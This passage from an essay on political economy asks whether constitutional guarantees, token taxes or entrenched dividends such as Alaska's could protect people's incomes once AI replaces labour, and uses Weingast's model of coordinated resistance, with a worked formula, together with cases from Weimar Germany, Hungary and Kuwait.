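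Even a fairly specific constitutional promise can fail to protect people's income. Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 promised support to anyone for whom the state could not find suitable work, which is close to what people would want if machines did the jobs. In June 1932, with more than five million people unemployed, the government cut unemployment benefits by over a fifth by emergency decree.

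### How a text helps people resist together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained why rulers sometimes obey constitutions. In his model, a ruler can survive opposition from one group of citizens but not from two groups acting together. Each group would resist an abuse if it expected the other to join in. But the groups may disagree about what counts as an abuse, and a group that resists alone suffers without stopping it. A constitution helps by setting limits that everyone can see. If each group expects the other to resist when the ruler breaks them, the ruler has good reason to obey them.

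To illustrate Weingast's argument with invented numbers, suppose two groups each receive 10 and the ruler wants to cut both payments to 4. Resisting costs a group 1. If both resist and win, each ends up with 9, while a group that resists alone ends up with 3. Resisting is worthwhile if a group thinks the other has more than a one-in-six chance of joining. A clear constitutional rule could raise that chance from one in ten to nine in ten without making anyone stronger. Officials and soldiers face much the same choice, since refusing an unlawful order is safer when colleagues refuse too.

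A group is harder to defend when the ruler singles it out. If the ruler cuts only one group's payment, the other group must spend 1 unit to protect somebody else's money. It might do so if it expected help when its own payment was cut. In Weingast's model, the ruler can discourage this by sharing the gains with the group that stays quiet.

Labour-replacing AI could undermine this kind of cooperation even if everyone agreed that the ruler had broken the constitution. Let *p* be the chance that the other group joins, *s* the chance that joint resistance succeeds, *L* the size of the cut and *c* the cost of resisting. A group gains from resisting when

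*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

A constitution can raise *p*, but *s* depends on strikes, soldiers and other leverage that AI might weaken. If robot police reduced *s* to one in ten, a group could expect to recover at most 0.1 × 6, or 0.6, which is less than the 1 it would lose by resisting. Neither group would resist, even if it were certain that the other would join.

The same formula explains why constitutions are poor at stopping small cuts. If people lose 1 by resisting, a cut of 0.5 is not worth resisting even when success is certain, and a ruler could repeat the cut every year. Voting is much less of a burden than revolt, so elections are a better defence against small cuts as long as they still decide policy.

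If somebody else defended the constitution, recipients themselves would not need to punish violations. Human soldiers could defend it, as could owners who relied on the same courts. AI systems designed to refuse unlawful orders could also do so, regardless of whether others refused.

### Attempts to entrench Alaska's dividend

Alaskans have tried to protect a cash payment, the Permanent Fund dividend, in the state constitution while they still had both jobs and votes. An amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber (27 of 40 representatives and 14 of 20 senators) and then a majority of voters. In 2019, Governor Dunleavy proposed an amendment requiring a public vote before any change to the dividend formula. In 2021, he proposed reserving half of the state's yearly draw on the Permanent Fund for dividends. The legislature approved neither, so neither went to voters.

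Paying out half of the current $4 billion draw would give each recipient about $3,000 instead of $1,000. The state would then have to find another $1.3 billion a year, nearly as much as schools received in the governor's latest budget. Legislators who wanted to keep deciding how to spend the money could block the amendment by withholding their votes.

Alaska's experience also provides some evidence that entrenchment works. Legislators have repeatedly cut the dividend but left the fund's constitutionally protected principal alone. But they have had less reason to challenge that protection because they can spend the earnings.

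### The case for acting early

If a payment is this hard to entrench while people have leverage, it would probably be harder once they had lost that leverage. *A small sketch of a vital problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to get their guarantees "upfront" and calls it a mistake to wait until workers have lost their bargaining power.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same argument in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* for a tax on the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would pay 10 cents of each dollar it charged for tokens to the country where the customer used them. They want such taxes passed before governments "lose all incentives to do so".

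Irwin and colleagues support this with an exaggerated account of oil states. They include Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, although its oil money built schools and clinics. A better reason, from Acemoglu and Robinson's model of promises made under threat, is that people with temporary power should use it to win lasting rights. Companies may also resist less while none of them expects to pay much, as with the Windfall Clause.

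In reply to critics who fear the tax would harm innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest that it could start only once AI has transformed economic growth. This fits their advice to act early if a government passes the law now and the tax starts automatically. A government that waits for the growth before voting loses the advantage of acting early. Even with an automatic tax, someone would have to decide when growth has become transformative, and companies would have a strong interest in disputing that decision.

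An early rule might also tax the wrong thing. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Auditors do not yet have a reliable way to count tokens from outside a company, and firms that run their own models could avoid the tax. A constitutional rule that taxed tokens might be useless within decades. Harlan similarly observed that Social Security's rules rest on economic predictions that will partly turn out to be wrong.

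A country could entrench the right to an income and leave the taxes to ordinary law. Germany has a similar arrangement, in which parliament must fund a minimum income but chooses how to calculate it. The more discretion parliament has, however, the more a hostile majority can cut the payments.

An early guarantee might also fix too low a sum. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in certain civil cases worth more than $20, and that figure has not changed since 1791. A share of output would keep up with growth, but it could still start too low. Five per cent of American output would give each person about $4,500 a year today. It would reach $18,000 if output per head quadrupled, but that is little help to someone who loses their wages before then. Opponents of a higher payment could also argue that the constitution had already settled the amount.

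A constitution could let an ordinary majority raise the payment but require two-thirds of the legislature and a referendum to cut it. A government that set the payment too high in a good year could then be unable to afford it in a recession. To allow for this, the rule could permit temporary cuts that the government must later repay, as Latvia's court did.

The most serious objection to relying on a constitution is that whoever later holds power could change or suspend it. In 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay for public employees. Within weeks the governing party, which held more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, amended the constitution to remove most tax and budget laws from the court's control, and passed the tax again. In 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended parts of the country's constitution without amending it.

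Germany's Basic Law forbids any majority, however large, from amending the principles of human dignity and the social state, from which the court derived the right to a minimum income. A hostile government could still appoint judges who interpreted the right narrowly, or ignore the judges if it controlled the security forces. Supporters of early guarantees can reply that the government would then have to break the law openly. In Weingast's model, an open violation makes people more likely to resist together, but resistance helps them only if they still have the means to win.
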